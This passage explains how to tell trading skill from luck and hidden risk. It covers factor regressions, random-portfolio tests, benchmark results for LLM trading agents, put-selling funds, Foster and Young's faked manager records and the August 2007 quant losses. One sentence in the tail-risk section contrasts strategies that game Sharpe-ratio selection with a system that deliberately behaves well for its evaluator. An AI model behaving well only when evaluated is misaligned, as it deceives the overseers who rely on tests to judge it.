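The estimate of alpha depends on which factors the analyst includes. If the firm left out momentum, and momentum was unrelated to the market, it would estimate alpha at 8 points instead of 5.

Adding factors can also hide skill. Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Pedersen found in 2018 that Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had a significant alpha against the usual factors, but not after they added factors for low-risk and high-quality stocks. Buffett had been buying such stocks for decades before researchers defined those factors, so the regression doesn't show that he lacked skill.

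The regression also assumes that exposures stay constant. Suppose the market alternates between gaining 4% and losing 4% a month, and a strategy holds an index fund in the good months and cash in the bad ones. The regression gives a $\beta$ of 0.5 and an alpha of 2% a month, although all of the strategy's gains came from timing rather than stock selection. Bad timing lowers alpha. In the 2020 crash, Wang's AI agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Some of their negative alpha that year may therefore reflect poor timing rather than poor stock selection.

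An analyst who can see the holdings can measure exposures day by day. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, first estimate what each style paid that day across all the stocks in an index. This leaves a remainder, $\varepsilon_{i,t}$, for each stock $i$ that its style doesn't explain. They then weight these remainders by the share of the portfolio, $w_{i,t-1}$, that the strategy held in each stock beforehand:

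$$\alpha_t = \sum_i w_{i,t-1}\,\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

This measures stock selection alone, because gains and losses from changing exposures go to the market and the styles.

Neither method can account for a risk that nobody has included. A strategy might buy stocks that are hard to sell in a panic and earn a little extra each month for taking that risk. If no factor measures that risk, the extra return will look like alpha until a panic comes.

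### Replacing the choices with random ones

The second method needs no list of factors. It compares the strategy with copies of itself that choose at random:

1. Keep the date and size of every position, and note each stock's sector.
2. Replace each stock with a random one from the same sector.
3. Calculate the return of this random version, with the same trading costs.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see where the real return ranks.

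A strategy with no skill in picking stocks is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its expected percentile is the 50th. Suppose the random versions of the firm's strategy beat cash by 11 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The real strategy, which beat cash by 15 points, would be at about the 91st percentile. That is mildly encouraging, but the firm would have earned most of the profit with random stocks.

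The test measures only the value of the choices it randomizes. If the copies keep the strategy's sectors, they also keep any profit from choosing good sectors, and the same goes for its dates and any profit from timing. The committee can randomize one choice at a time to see which ones mattered.

An advantage of the random versions over the regression is that they draw from the same list of stocks as the strategy, so they also benefit if the list contains only companies that survived. However, their risks may differ from the strategy's. A strategy that always picks the most volatile stock in each sector will tend to beat its random copies in a rising market, so the committee should use the regression as well.

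The number of random copies limits how strong the evidence can be. If none of 1,000 copies beats the strategy, the analyst can say only that the chance of this happening by luck is about 1 in 1,000. A Bonferroni correction for 100 trials requires a chance of 1 in 2,000 or less, so the firm would need at least 1,999 copies.

### The results of rta-bench-1

Wang applied both methods to AI agents in rta-bench-1, the benchmark that supplied the earlier evidence on leakage and random seeds. Each agent started with $100,000, paid trading costs, and could hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks. It could not borrow money or bet against a stock. Before each decision, it received prices, indicators and recent headlines.

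The six models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They traded the rally from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Of the 91 runs, 48 hid the stocks' names and the dates. In those 48, the models compared with simple alternatives as follows:

| Total return | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, lowest to highest average | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
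| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| Four other simple rules, lowest to highest | −6.5% to 4.9% | −16.3% to −4.2% | 2.2% to 27.6% |

The models looked best in 2022, when all six lost less than the S&P 500 fund. But they had only 44% of their money in stocks on average, and a portfolio that was half cash would have lost about half as much as the market.

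Wang emphasizes that the trend-following rule made more money than every agent in 2026 and 2020. This is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems, because that rule was the best of five. In 2026, the other four rules did worse than four of the six models, and in 2022 the trend rule did worse than five of them. A committee that wants a fair comparison should choose its simple rule before seeing the results.

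Wang's regression used four factors: the market, small companies, growth stocks and momentum. No run's alpha was significant, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. Exposures accounted for 78% of the median run's return, but the other 22% was not necessarily skill, because Wang added the sizes of the parts and ignored their signs. A run that gained 7 points from exposures and lost 2 through alpha would also count as 78%.

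The random comparison gave a similar result. Wang swapped the stock in every purchase and sale for a random one from the same sector, 1,000 times. On average, a run's decisions ranked at the 54th percentile. That is only 1.3 standard errors above the 50th even if the 91 runs are treated as independent, which they weren't, because many shared a model and a market. When Wang swapped the stocks in whole portfolios instead, the average was the 48th percentile. It rose to the 55th when the replacements could come from any sector, so choosing sectors may have helped slightly.

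Wang also concludes that the agents sold too early, because the stocks they sold beat the S&P 500 fund by 0.32% over the next five trading days. This evidence is weaker because the stocks they bought also beat the fund, by 0.18%, and the list consisted of 56 favoured companies that had done well.

A simple alternative can also show whether a complicated set of instructions is needed. In a smaller study with nine stocks and index funds, Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna four risk rules, including a stop-loss and a limit on each position. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the rules raised the model's return by 12.6 points in 2022 and lowered it by 25.5 points in 2020. Telling the model to keep 30% in cash had a similar effect, raising the 2022 return by 11.9 points and lowering the 2020 return by 21.4 points.

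These results don't show how well the strongest AI systems would trade. The models were small or mid-size, and they made one decision a week in a single reply, without tools or long-term memory. They traded only the stocks of very large US companies, whose prices respond quickly to news. An agent with private data or a faster news feed might do better.

### Random and passive portfolios that made money

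Gencay included a portfolio with random weights in the study of 39 exchange-traded funds. The random portfolio gained 23% from 2017 to 2025, and its Sharpe ratio of 0.55 was higher than the momentum rule's 0.49. Its ratio over the previous ten years was −0.57. A portfolio with random weights can therefore be profitable over nine years of new data.

The same tests did approve two passive portfolios. Gencay certified a portfolio if the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio on the later data was entirely above zero:

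| Portfolio, 2017–2025 | Total return | Sharpe ratio | 95% interval | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 249% | 0.85 | 0.24 to 1.53 | Yes |
| All 39 funds in equal amounts | 108% | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.46 | Yes |
| Random weights | 23% | 0.55 | −0.06 to 1.18 | No |

The tests can therefore certify a strategy, which makes their rejections more informative. But certification here means only that the return was probably not luck around a true average of zero. It doesn't show skill, because an opaque strategy could pass by holding an S&P 500 fund, which has no alpha against the S&P 500.

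Comparing a strategy with a passive alternative can also settle a question that the strategy's own returns leave open. Gencay tested a set of their own earlier trading rules for gold, which gained 34% from 2007 to 2016 and lost 13% from 2017 to 2025. The later Sharpe ratio had an interval from −0.77 to 0.49, so the rules might still have had some value. But holding gold returned 257% over the same nine years, and in a day-by-day comparison, the chance of such a gap arising by luck was below 1 in 1,000.

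### Results from stronger models

Zhu and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on the 300 large Chinese stocks in the CSI 300 index. The test ran from January 2024 to April 2026, and the researchers hid the stocks' names and the dates. To check whether models could still recognize the data, they asked ten models to identify the stocks and dates. The best model got both roughly right only 1.5% of the time.

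For five of the ten models, the median run beat the index's 36.9% return. Qwen3.6-Plus, from Alibaba, did best with 85.3%. Its average return across runs was 70.3%. The general rise in stocks contributed 41.8 points of that and styles contributed 29.2, while stock selection lost 0.7. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from stock selection, by 0.2 points over the whole period. The worst, Kimi K2.6, lost 77.8 points through selection.

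The choice between median and average matters here too. GPT-5.5's median run returned 61.3%, but its average was 36.9%, the same as the index.

Zhu and colleagues also trained 18 conventional machine-learning models on earlier prices. The best returned 86.6%, slightly more than Qwen3.6-Plus, and had a Sharpe ratio of 2.02 compared with Qwen's 1.13. Some of its performance is probably luck, since it was the best of 18, but a firm should still ask whether a much simpler model could do the job. The language models saw only prices and trading volumes, so this test couldn't measure how well they analyse companies or news.

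Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from their live trading system with three newer models, including Claude Fable 5. When the models had to pick a trade, their choices ranked between the 48.6th and 50.8th percentiles, where chance gives 50. The situations came from only seven days, so the test could have missed a small edge.

Their live agents also did worse than human traders on the same exchange. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made money on 41% of completed trades, while a sample of retail traders did so on 50%. Most of the agents traded simulated money. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured better traders.

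### Live contests

In live contests, AI agents can't have seen future prices in advance, but most contests are too short to measure skill. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in late 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that four lost money, from $3,081 for Claude Sonnet to $6,267 for ChatGPT. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports that Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek gained $489.

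Together the six models lost 28% of their money, and Nof1 blamed trading costs for much of the early losses. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from two weeks of trading has a standard error of about 5, so Qwen's win is almost no evidence of skill. Simulating random trades with the same fees and borrowing would have shown how much a trader with no skill should expect to lose.

In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) claim to have found real ability. They had four agent designs, run with several models, trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies for two months. Their headline result is an agent using GPT-4.1 that traded Tesla with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the stock. However, the agent returned 40.8%, less than the 46.9% from holding Tesla. Even if the agent's daily returns had a correlation of 0.9 with Tesla's, the 0.47 gap between the Sharpe ratios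 would have a standard error of about 1.1.

The same agent's other results were mixed. It gained 3.8% on the drug company BioMarin while the stock fell 6.9%, but lost 3.3% on Bitcoin while Bitcoin rose 0.7%. The agent's Sharpe ratio on Tesla was lower than that of holding the stock when it used GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of GPT-4.1. An agent could produce this record with or without a real edge.

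Yu, Li and You (2025) tested 21 models live for 50 days in *LiveTradeBench* and found that a high chatbot ranking did not predict good trading. They also report that some models used live news and prices effectively to adapt their decisions, though this does not show that the models profited from doing so. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap between financial knowledge and trading results in a live contest with hourly trades and simulated money.

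In sports betting, even a losing strategy needs to be compared with random bets. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money in a re-creation of the 2023–24 Premier League season. Bookmakers build a profit margin into their odds, and if that margin is 5%, random bets lose about 5% of the money staked. A model that lost 2% would therefore have shown some skill, though it would still have done better not to bet.

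## Looking for steady gains that hide rare large losses

A strategy can beat an index fund and random copies of itself for years by risking large losses that haven't happened yet. If the hypothetical firm's five years of data contain no crash, none of the earlier checks will show what the strategy would lose in one. The risk committee therefore has to examine what the strategy holds and how it would behave in conditions missing from the data.

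### How selling insurance can look like skill

On his blog, Econbrowser, the economist James Hamilton gives an example of a put option, the crash insurance mentioned earlier. When the S&P 500 was at about 1,250, an investor could spend about $750 on a put that paid $100 for every point the index was below 1,150 on a set date. If the index was above 1,150 on that date, the seller kept the $750. If it had fallen by 20%, to 1,000, the seller owed $15,000.

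Lo's imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, did nothing but sell such puts. They lasted up to three months and paid out only if the index fell by more than about 7%. The fund started with $10 million and sold more puts as its capital grew. Its simulated record was:

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
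| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

A reader of Econbrowser noticed an error in the 1992 profits. The first 2,300 contracts brought in $1.06 million, but Lo's schedule lists $1.87 million. Correcting this and a smaller error in the other direction lowers the 1992 return from 46.9% to about 39%, which would still have impressed most investors.

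The record did contain a warning. In August and September 1998, the fund lost almost a third of its value, about twice as much as the index. But it gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have taken the recovery as proof that the fund could survive a bad market.

The fund's first trade shows how wrong that would have been. It sold the 2,300 contracts when the index was at 387, and they paid out if the index fell below 360. If the index had fallen 8.9% by the time they expired, matching its worst month in the sample, the fund would have lost about $0.6 million. A 20% fall, slightly smaller than that of October 1987, would have cost the fund $10.5 million, more than it had.

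Investors have lost money this way. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) describes a Dallas hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, that claimed the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. According to the press account the paper cites, the fund had apparently sold puts, and said it could lose money only if stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago lost almost $43 million.

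### Why the Sharpe ratio rewards it

The standard deviation in a Sharpe ratio reflects only past returns, and an insurance seller's returns look high and fairly steady until the crash comes. The earlier correction for lopsided returns has the same weakness.

The ratio also counts an unusually good year as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined an analyst who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better over the next year. Buying those and betting against the rest would have made money every year from 1981 to 1999, with an average gain of about 64% in a typical industry. But the gains varied so much that in half of the industries the Sharpe ratio was only slightly above 3 or lower.

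A manager can raise the Sharpe ratio by giving up the best outcomes in exchange for steady income. Goetzmann and colleagues derived the payoff with the highest ratio that someone with no skill can achieve. It has capped gains and a long tail of losses. A manager can come close to it by selling both puts, which are options that pay the buyer when prices fall, and calls, which pay when prices rise.

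If options are fairly priced and returns are normal, trading options without skill can raise an index's Sharpe ratio from 1, close to the S&P 500's in Lo's sample, to at most 1.31. Lo's hypothetical put-selling fund, Capital Decimation Partners, reached 1.94, probably because its eight years included no severe crash or because buyers paid more for the puts than they were worth.

If buyers overpay for puts, selling them can be a reasonable business. Lo compares it to catastrophe insurance, where companies estimate the possible losses and keep reserves to pay them. He objects when investors take on this risk without knowing it.

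### How little a clean record shows

Suppose a disaster has a probability $p$ of happening in any year. An overseer who estimates $p$ from the share of years with a disaster, over $T$ years, has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. Lo asked how many years it would take to get this down to one percentage point if the true probability is 5%:

$$T = \frac{p(1-p)}{0.01^2} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.0001} = 475 \text{ years}$$

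If a strategy has a 5% chance of disaster each year, an estimate of that chance from five years of data has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points, about twice the chance itself. The strategy would get through five years without a disaster 77% of the time. Even a strategy with a 45% yearly chance would do so about 5% of the time, so five years without a disaster barely rule that out. Daily returns don't help, because they contain no more disasters than yearly ones.

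Lo points out that hedge fund returns have far more extreme losses than a bell curve predicts. An analyst who assumes a bell curve and estimates the chance of a disaster from the standard deviation of returns will therefore get an answer that looks more precise than it is.

### Faking a record with fair bets

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, describe an imaginary manager called Oz, who has no skill. He raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by 10 percentage points a year. His first year goes as follows:

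1. Oz sells bets on an event with a 10% chance of happening that year, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500. Each bet costs the buyer $100,000 and pays $1 million if the event happens.
2. He sells 111 of them. The $11.1 million he receives, added to his investors' $100 million, is just enough to pay every buyer.
3. He puts all the money in Treasury bills that earn 4%.
4. If the event doesn't happen, the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a gain of 15.5%. If it does, Oz pays out $111 million and his investors have about $4.5 million left.

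The fund manager repeats this strategy every year. Each year has a 90% chance of going well, so he has a 59% chance of five good years in a row ($0.9^5 = 0.59$). His average return before fees, including bad years, is about what Treasury bills pay. But he charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any gain above the bond rate, so he can expect over $19 million in fees in five years. He never borrows and can always pay what he owes, so checking the fund for debt would not reveal a problem.

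Foster and Young prove that this works for any target. Let $x_t$ be the excess return multiple in year $t$, meaning the fund's growth divided by its benchmark's. Beating the benchmark by 10% gives a multiple of 1.10. A manager without skill can copy any sequence of multiples of 1 or more with probability

$$\frac{1}{x_1 \times x_2 \times \cdots \times x_T}$$

To get a multiple of 1.10 in one year, the manager sells fair bets that lose with a probability of $1 - 1/1.10$, or about 9.1%. The fund then has a 90.9% chance of finishing 10% ahead of its benchmark, and otherwise loses everything. Since $0.909 \times 1.10 = 1$, the bets haven't changed the fund's average result. Doing this for five years works with probability $1/1.10^5$, or 0.62. (Oz's chance is slightly lower because he beats his benchmark by 11%.)

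Foster and Young give the chances for other targets:

| Excess return a year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reporting doesn't make faking harder. A manager who reports daily can sell smaller bets each day and still have the same overall chance of lasting five years.

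The hypothetical strategy beat cash by 15 percentage points a year for five years. A worthless strategy would have about a 1-in-2,500 chance of matching its Sharpe ratio through ordinary luck, but a worthless strategy that sold bets with steady gains and rare large losses would have about a 50% chance of earning as much.

Very high returns over a long period are harder to fake. Hamilton was responding to an article about Medallion, a secretive hedge fund that had returned 33.21% a year from 1990 to 2004. If cash paid 4%, a manager selling fair bets would have had about a 1-in-40 chance of matching that return. Hamilton advised against investing in any fund solely because it had ten exceptional years. This advice is sensible when there are thousands of funds to choose from, but it would have ruled out Medallion, which kept earning exceptional returns for years.

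### Why changing the pay doesn't solve it

If Oz were paid his fees only after ten years, he could fake a smaller gain and wait. If he gets a fifth of the fund's gain beyond its benchmark, and the benchmark doubles in that time, faking 3% a year gives him a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million.

Investors could instead require a deposit. Suppose a manager must leave $10 million in escrow for five years and loses it if the fund fails. A skilled manager who could have beaten the benchmark by 10% a year with that money gives up about $6.1 million, so she will accept only if the fee is higher than that. An unskilled manager who copies her returns has a 62% chance of earning the fee and a 38% chance of losing the $10 million, so he also comes out ahead on average only if the fee is above $6.1 million. Any deposit large enough to keep him out also keeps her out, unless he is risk-averse.

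The published version of Foster and Young's *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that no payment scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. It proposes letting investors see managers' positions and strategies.

Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, get around this result by making managers compete. The investor pools the managers' deposits and divides them according to performance, so the better managers receive money from the worse ones as compensation for tying up their own. In their model, only the best managers choose to take part. The scheme fails if a manager can earn more than 100% in one period, and Lagziel and Lehrer present it as a possibility rather than a recommendation.

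The hypothetical firm can apply only part of Foster and Young's remedy, because it can see the strategy's positions but not why it takes them. But the firm can run the strategy on invented prices and see how it trades, which an outside investor in a secretive fund can't do.

### Scores that resist gaming

Goetzmann and the same colleagues later looked for a score that nobody could raise without skill. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), they showed that one exists under certain conditions. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, gives the formula, which in terms of excess return multiples is

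$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^{\,1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, $\Delta t$ is the length of each in years, and cash is the benchmark. $\gamma$, often 2 or 3, sets how heavily losses count. The score is the steady return above cash that an investor with risk aversion $\gamma$ would find as good as the actual, uneven returns.

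When $\gamma$ is 3, each year contributes $1/x_t^2$ to the average. One of Oz's good years contributes 0.81. A bad year leaves the fund with about 4% of what cash would have given it, and contributes about 550. If he has nine good years and one bad one, his average yearly return is still slightly above cash, but his score is as bad as if the fund had lost 87% every year.

Selling fair bets therefore lowers a manager's expected score, because the rare loss counts for much more than the frequent gains. But until the loss happens, the score is no better than the Sharpe ratio at revealing the risk. After five good years, Oz would score 10.5% a year, the same as a skilled manager with the same returns.

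Foster and Young (2010) note that managers can game any payment scheme but not every performance measure. This is because a score can fall far enough to reflect the full loss, while a manager's pay can't. Oz can lose his deposit and his future fees, but he can't repay $100 million, so faking can be worthwhile for him even though it lowers his expected score.

The score may also change little with moderate tail risk. Maillard's main example uses a $\gamma$ of 3 and a monthly standard deviation of 6%, close to that of Capital Decimation Partners. With these values, ordinary volatility lowers the score by about 0.54 percentage points a month. One unit of negative skewness increases that reduction by only about 3%, or less than 0.02 percentage points.

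### How a strategy can do this by accident

Oz takes this risk knowingly, but others may take it without realizing. Foster and Young cite research finding that many stock hedge funds have payoffs like those from selling puts, and note that this doesn't prove their managers intended it. Goetzmann and colleagues give the example of merger arbitrage, in which a fund buys shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover. The fund usually makes a small gain when the deal closes, but can lose a lot if the deal collapses.

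A learned strategy could probably end up in the same position. If a firm trains or selects strategies by their Sharpe ratio on data without a crash, those that collect small payments for taking crash risk will score well, and the data won't show the losses they risk. This is an inference from the mathematics, since none of these studies trained a strategy to test it. The strategy wouldn't need to detect that it was being tested, as a system that deliberately behaves well for its evaluator would.

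A learned strategy wouldn't need options either. Lo's second imaginary fund, which gets the same payoff from ordinary shares and borrowed money, holds 7,057 shares of one company when the price is $40. Three weeks later the price has fallen to $36.50 and the fund holds 33,013 shares. When the price recovers to $41.25, it holds only 2,441. The fund makes a little each time the price falls and recovers, but if the price keeps falling, the fund keeps borrowing to buy more.

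### Looking for the loss before it happens

The committee should first check the strategy's positions for obvious signs of hidden risk, such as options, borrowing, and bets that grow as losses mount. Goetzmann and colleagues found that a manager who has so far earned less than cash can best improve the final Sharpe ratio by borrowing heavily, so a strategy selected on that ratio might learn to raise its bets after losses. The firm can test for this by feeding the strategy invented prices in which one stock falls 2% a day for two weeks and checking whether it keeps buying that stock.

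Next, the firm should simulate crashes that aren't in its data. It could replay October 1987, then try a 20% fall overnight, which would leave no chance to sell. The firm should calculate what the strategy's current positions would lose, and also let the strategy trade through some of these crashes, because it may behave strangely on prices unlike any it was trained on. The report to the committee should give the loss in each event. Lo gives the example of a portfolio with a stated risk of $10 million for the coming week, when the real figure is $100 million if the S&P 500 falls by 5% or more and $1 million if it doesn't.

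The returns themselves may show a resemblance to option selling. Lo ran a regression with separate market sensitivities for rising and falling months:

$$R_t = \alpha + \beta^{+} M_t^{+} + \beta^{-} M_t^{-} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $M_t^{+}$ is the market's return in months when it rose and zero otherwise, and $M_t^{-}$ is the same for months when it fell. From 1996 to 1999, an index of hedge funds that bought stocks in emerging markets had a sensitivity of 0.16 to rises and 1.49 to falls. A 10% rise in the S&P 500 over a month would typically have added 1.6 percentage points to these funds' returns, while a 10% fall would have subtracted 14.9. The firm can also add the returns from selling puts to its regression as another factor and see how much alpha is left. Both methods need some market falls in the data, and neither can show what a fall much larger than those would do.

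Crash simulations would not have caught Oz, whose fund collapses when the stock market rises sharply. The committee should therefore also ask what would have to happen for the strategy to lose half its money. A program can search for the smallest combinations of price changes that would cause that loss, and people who know the market can judge how likely those are. Even if the search finds none, the strategy may still lose that much under conditions the search didn't cover.

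A large possible loss isn't always a reason to reject a strategy. Suppose simulations show that the hypothetical strategy would lose 60% in a crash year and beat cash by 15 points in all other years. If a crash comes once in 20 years, the strategy still beats cash by about 11 points a year on average. If one comes every five years, it only matches cash on average. The firm's record can't be used to tell which crash rate is right, because five years without a crash would happen 77% of the time at the lower rate and 33% at the higher one. The committee should decide using the pessimistic rate as well as its best guess.

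The firm could also restrict what the strategy trades, for example by banning options and borrowing. Banning options alone would not be enough, as Lo's second fund shows. He and Xiong argue in *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (2008) that managers' temptation to risk rare, large losses in other markets helps explain why investors so often confine them to one.

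Dividing money among several strategies may give little protection. Lo describes two funds whose returns are unrelated except for a shared shock, which strikes in one period out of 1,000 and has ten times the variance of either fund's ordinary returns. Their overall correlation is about 0.01, so they look like an ideal combination, but it rises to about 0.91 when the shock strikes. The committee should therefore run each simulated crash on all of the firm's strategies together.

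## Checking whether many strategies hold the same positions

A simulated crash takes the fall in prices as given. But prices can also fall because other funds are selling the same stocks, even while the market as a whole is calm. In August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative funds lost up to 30% of their money this way within days. The risk committee therefore needs to know who else holds the strategy's positions, which it can't learn from the strategy's own record.

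### Falling returns and rising leverage

Most of the funds hit hardest in August 2007 were market-neutral. They bought some stocks and bet against others in equal amounts, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly affect them.

The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed the event with a simple strategy that anyone could simulate. Each day, it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The amount it puts into stock $i$ on day $t$ is

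$$w_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of stocks, $R_{i,t-1}$ is the stock's return the day before, and $R_{m,t-1}$ is the average return of all the stocks that day. If the average stock rose 1% and one stock rose 3%, the strategy bets against that stock in proportion to the gap of 2 points.

This contrarian strategy makes money when prices that moved too far reverse. It loses when prices keep moving the same way, which happens when somebody sells a large portfolio over several days. Khandani and Lo therefore used it to detect large sales, and ignored trading costs that would have made it much less profitable.

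The contrarian strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo attribute this to growing competition, better trading technology and calmer markets. Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing more. Leverage is the total value of a fund's positions, both purchases and bets against stocks, divided by its capital. A fund with $100 million in purchases and $100 million in bets against stocks has leverage of 2:1 if its capital is $100 million, and 8:1 if its capital is $25 million. The strategy would have needed leverage of almost 8:1 in 2006 to match its average return in 1998 at 2:1.

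### From the first selling to the rebound

In a follow-up paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo simulated five portfolios based on well-known factors and analysed about 805 million trades. The three portfolios that favoured cheap stocks began to decline in early July. Late that month, trading became unusually heavy in stocks that the five factors ranked very high or very low. Khandani and Lo also estimate that a $5,000 trade on July 26 moved a stock's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on July 2.

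They date a first burst of selling to August 1, between 10:45 and 11:30 in the morning. A longer one began when the market opened on Monday, August 6. The contrarian strategy's returns that week were:

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Contrarian strategy at 2:1 | Contrarian strategy at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
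| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost a quarter of its money in three days, although the market rose on two of them. The daily version made a small gain on Monday, but a version that traded every five minutes lost money that day, as did some real funds.

The real losses were similar in size. Highbridge's statistical fund was down 18% for the month by Wednesday, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

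### How one fund's selling spreads

Khandani and Lo's explanation, which they call the unwind hypothesis, works as follows:

1. A large fund needs cash or wants to reduce its risk, so it closes its stock positions quickly.
2. It sells the stocks it owned, which pushes their prices down. It also buys back the stocks it had bet against, which pushes their prices up.
3. Other funds with similar positions lose money on both sides, even if there has been no news about any of the companies.
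4. These losses reduce the other funds' capital, so their leverage rises. To bring it down, they close some of their own positions, or their lenders force them to.
5. This moves the same prices further, and the losses spread to more funds.

Leverage makes the fourth step much worse. Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital and $800 million of positions, half long and half short. If prices move 0.5% against it on both sides, it loses $4 million. With $96 million of capital, it can hold only $768 million of positions at 8:1, so it has to close $32 million, or 4% of the total. At 2:1, the same price move would make it close only 1%.

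Normally, when a fund was selling in a hurry, other traders would buy from it and profit when prices recovered. By 2007, hedge funds did much of this trading, and unlike official market-makers, they had no duty to continue. Khandani and Lo suspect that some of them stopped on August 8, after losing money on the previous two days.

### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that selling pressure caused the losses. If bad news about the companies had been responsible, prices would probably not have recovered so quickly. By the close on Monday, August 13, all five factor portfolios were within 2% of their value on the morning of August 8.

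The losses were also largest where quantitative funds were most likely to trade. Khandani and Lo divided stocks into ten groups by company size. From August 7 to 9, the contrarian strategy at 2:1 leverage lost 9.3% in the fourth-smallest group. It lost 3.5% in the group of largest companies, where it had rarely earned much, and gained 2.5% in the group of smallest companies, whose shares are hard to trade in large amounts.

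The cause of the selling is much less certain. Khandani and Lo could not identify the first seller or show that there was only one. They suggest that a bank's trading desk or a fund with many strategies lost money on mortgage-related investments, then sold stocks because stocks were easy to sell. The timing fits, because firms finish valuing their portfolios a few days after the end of the month, and July had been a bad month for credit. But Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's trades or loans, and in both papers they ask readers to be sceptical.

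In 2007, they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. By 2008, they thought even the firms directly involved might not have understood the wider situation. Each firm could see its own losses and sales, but not how many other firms were also losing money and selling.

### Why each fund's own tests missed it

A fund could have passed all the earlier checks and still suffered these losses. A backtest assumes that past prices would have been the same however many people used the strategy. That assumption is reasonable for one small fund. But by 2007, many funds had found the same patterns in the same data, and they often used the same commercial software to build their portfolios. Together, they held enough to move prices sharply if several sold at once.

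In 2006, a committee that tested the contrarian strategy against an earlier crisis could have wrongly concluded that a credit crisis would not hurt the strategy. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Yet the strategy's worst day that August and September was a loss of only 1.62% at 2:1 leverage, and it gained 6.59% the next day.

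Khandani and Lo give three possible reasons for the difference. In 1998, fewer firms traded both credit and stocks, less money followed such strategies, and funds may have borrowed less. A longer backtest doesn't solve the problem, because the older data may come from a market where few others used the strategy.

Regressions would have missed the risk too, because analysts had no factor for being popular with other quantitative funds. Khandani and Lo suggest that the losses revealed such shared factors, which investors could then measure.

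### Real skill or an unmeasured risk

The losses don't prove that the funds' earlier profits were luck. Khandani and Lo imagine many funds buying stocks with odd identification numbers and betting against those with even numbers. There is no reason for this to make money in normal times. But if one large fund closed its positions quickly, all the others would lose money. They would probably gain if prices then recovered, so the rebound on August 10 isn't evidence of skill either.

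The contrarian strategy's longer record suggests it had a real edge before trading costs. At 2:1, its three-day loss of 6.85% equaled about 46 days of its average profit in 2006. An investor who borrowed little could have afforded such a loss every year or two. But some of that profit was probably payment for an unmeasured risk, so the strategy was less attractive than its record suggested.

When more funds enter the same trade, they reduce its profits and make a forced sale more damaging. This differs from catastrophe insurance, Lo's earlier comparison, because the number of insurers doesn't affect the number of hurricanes. Khandani and Lo reject the excuse that a strategy works except in 25-standard-deviation events. Under a bell curve, such a day would practically never happen, so the estimate of risk must have been wrong.

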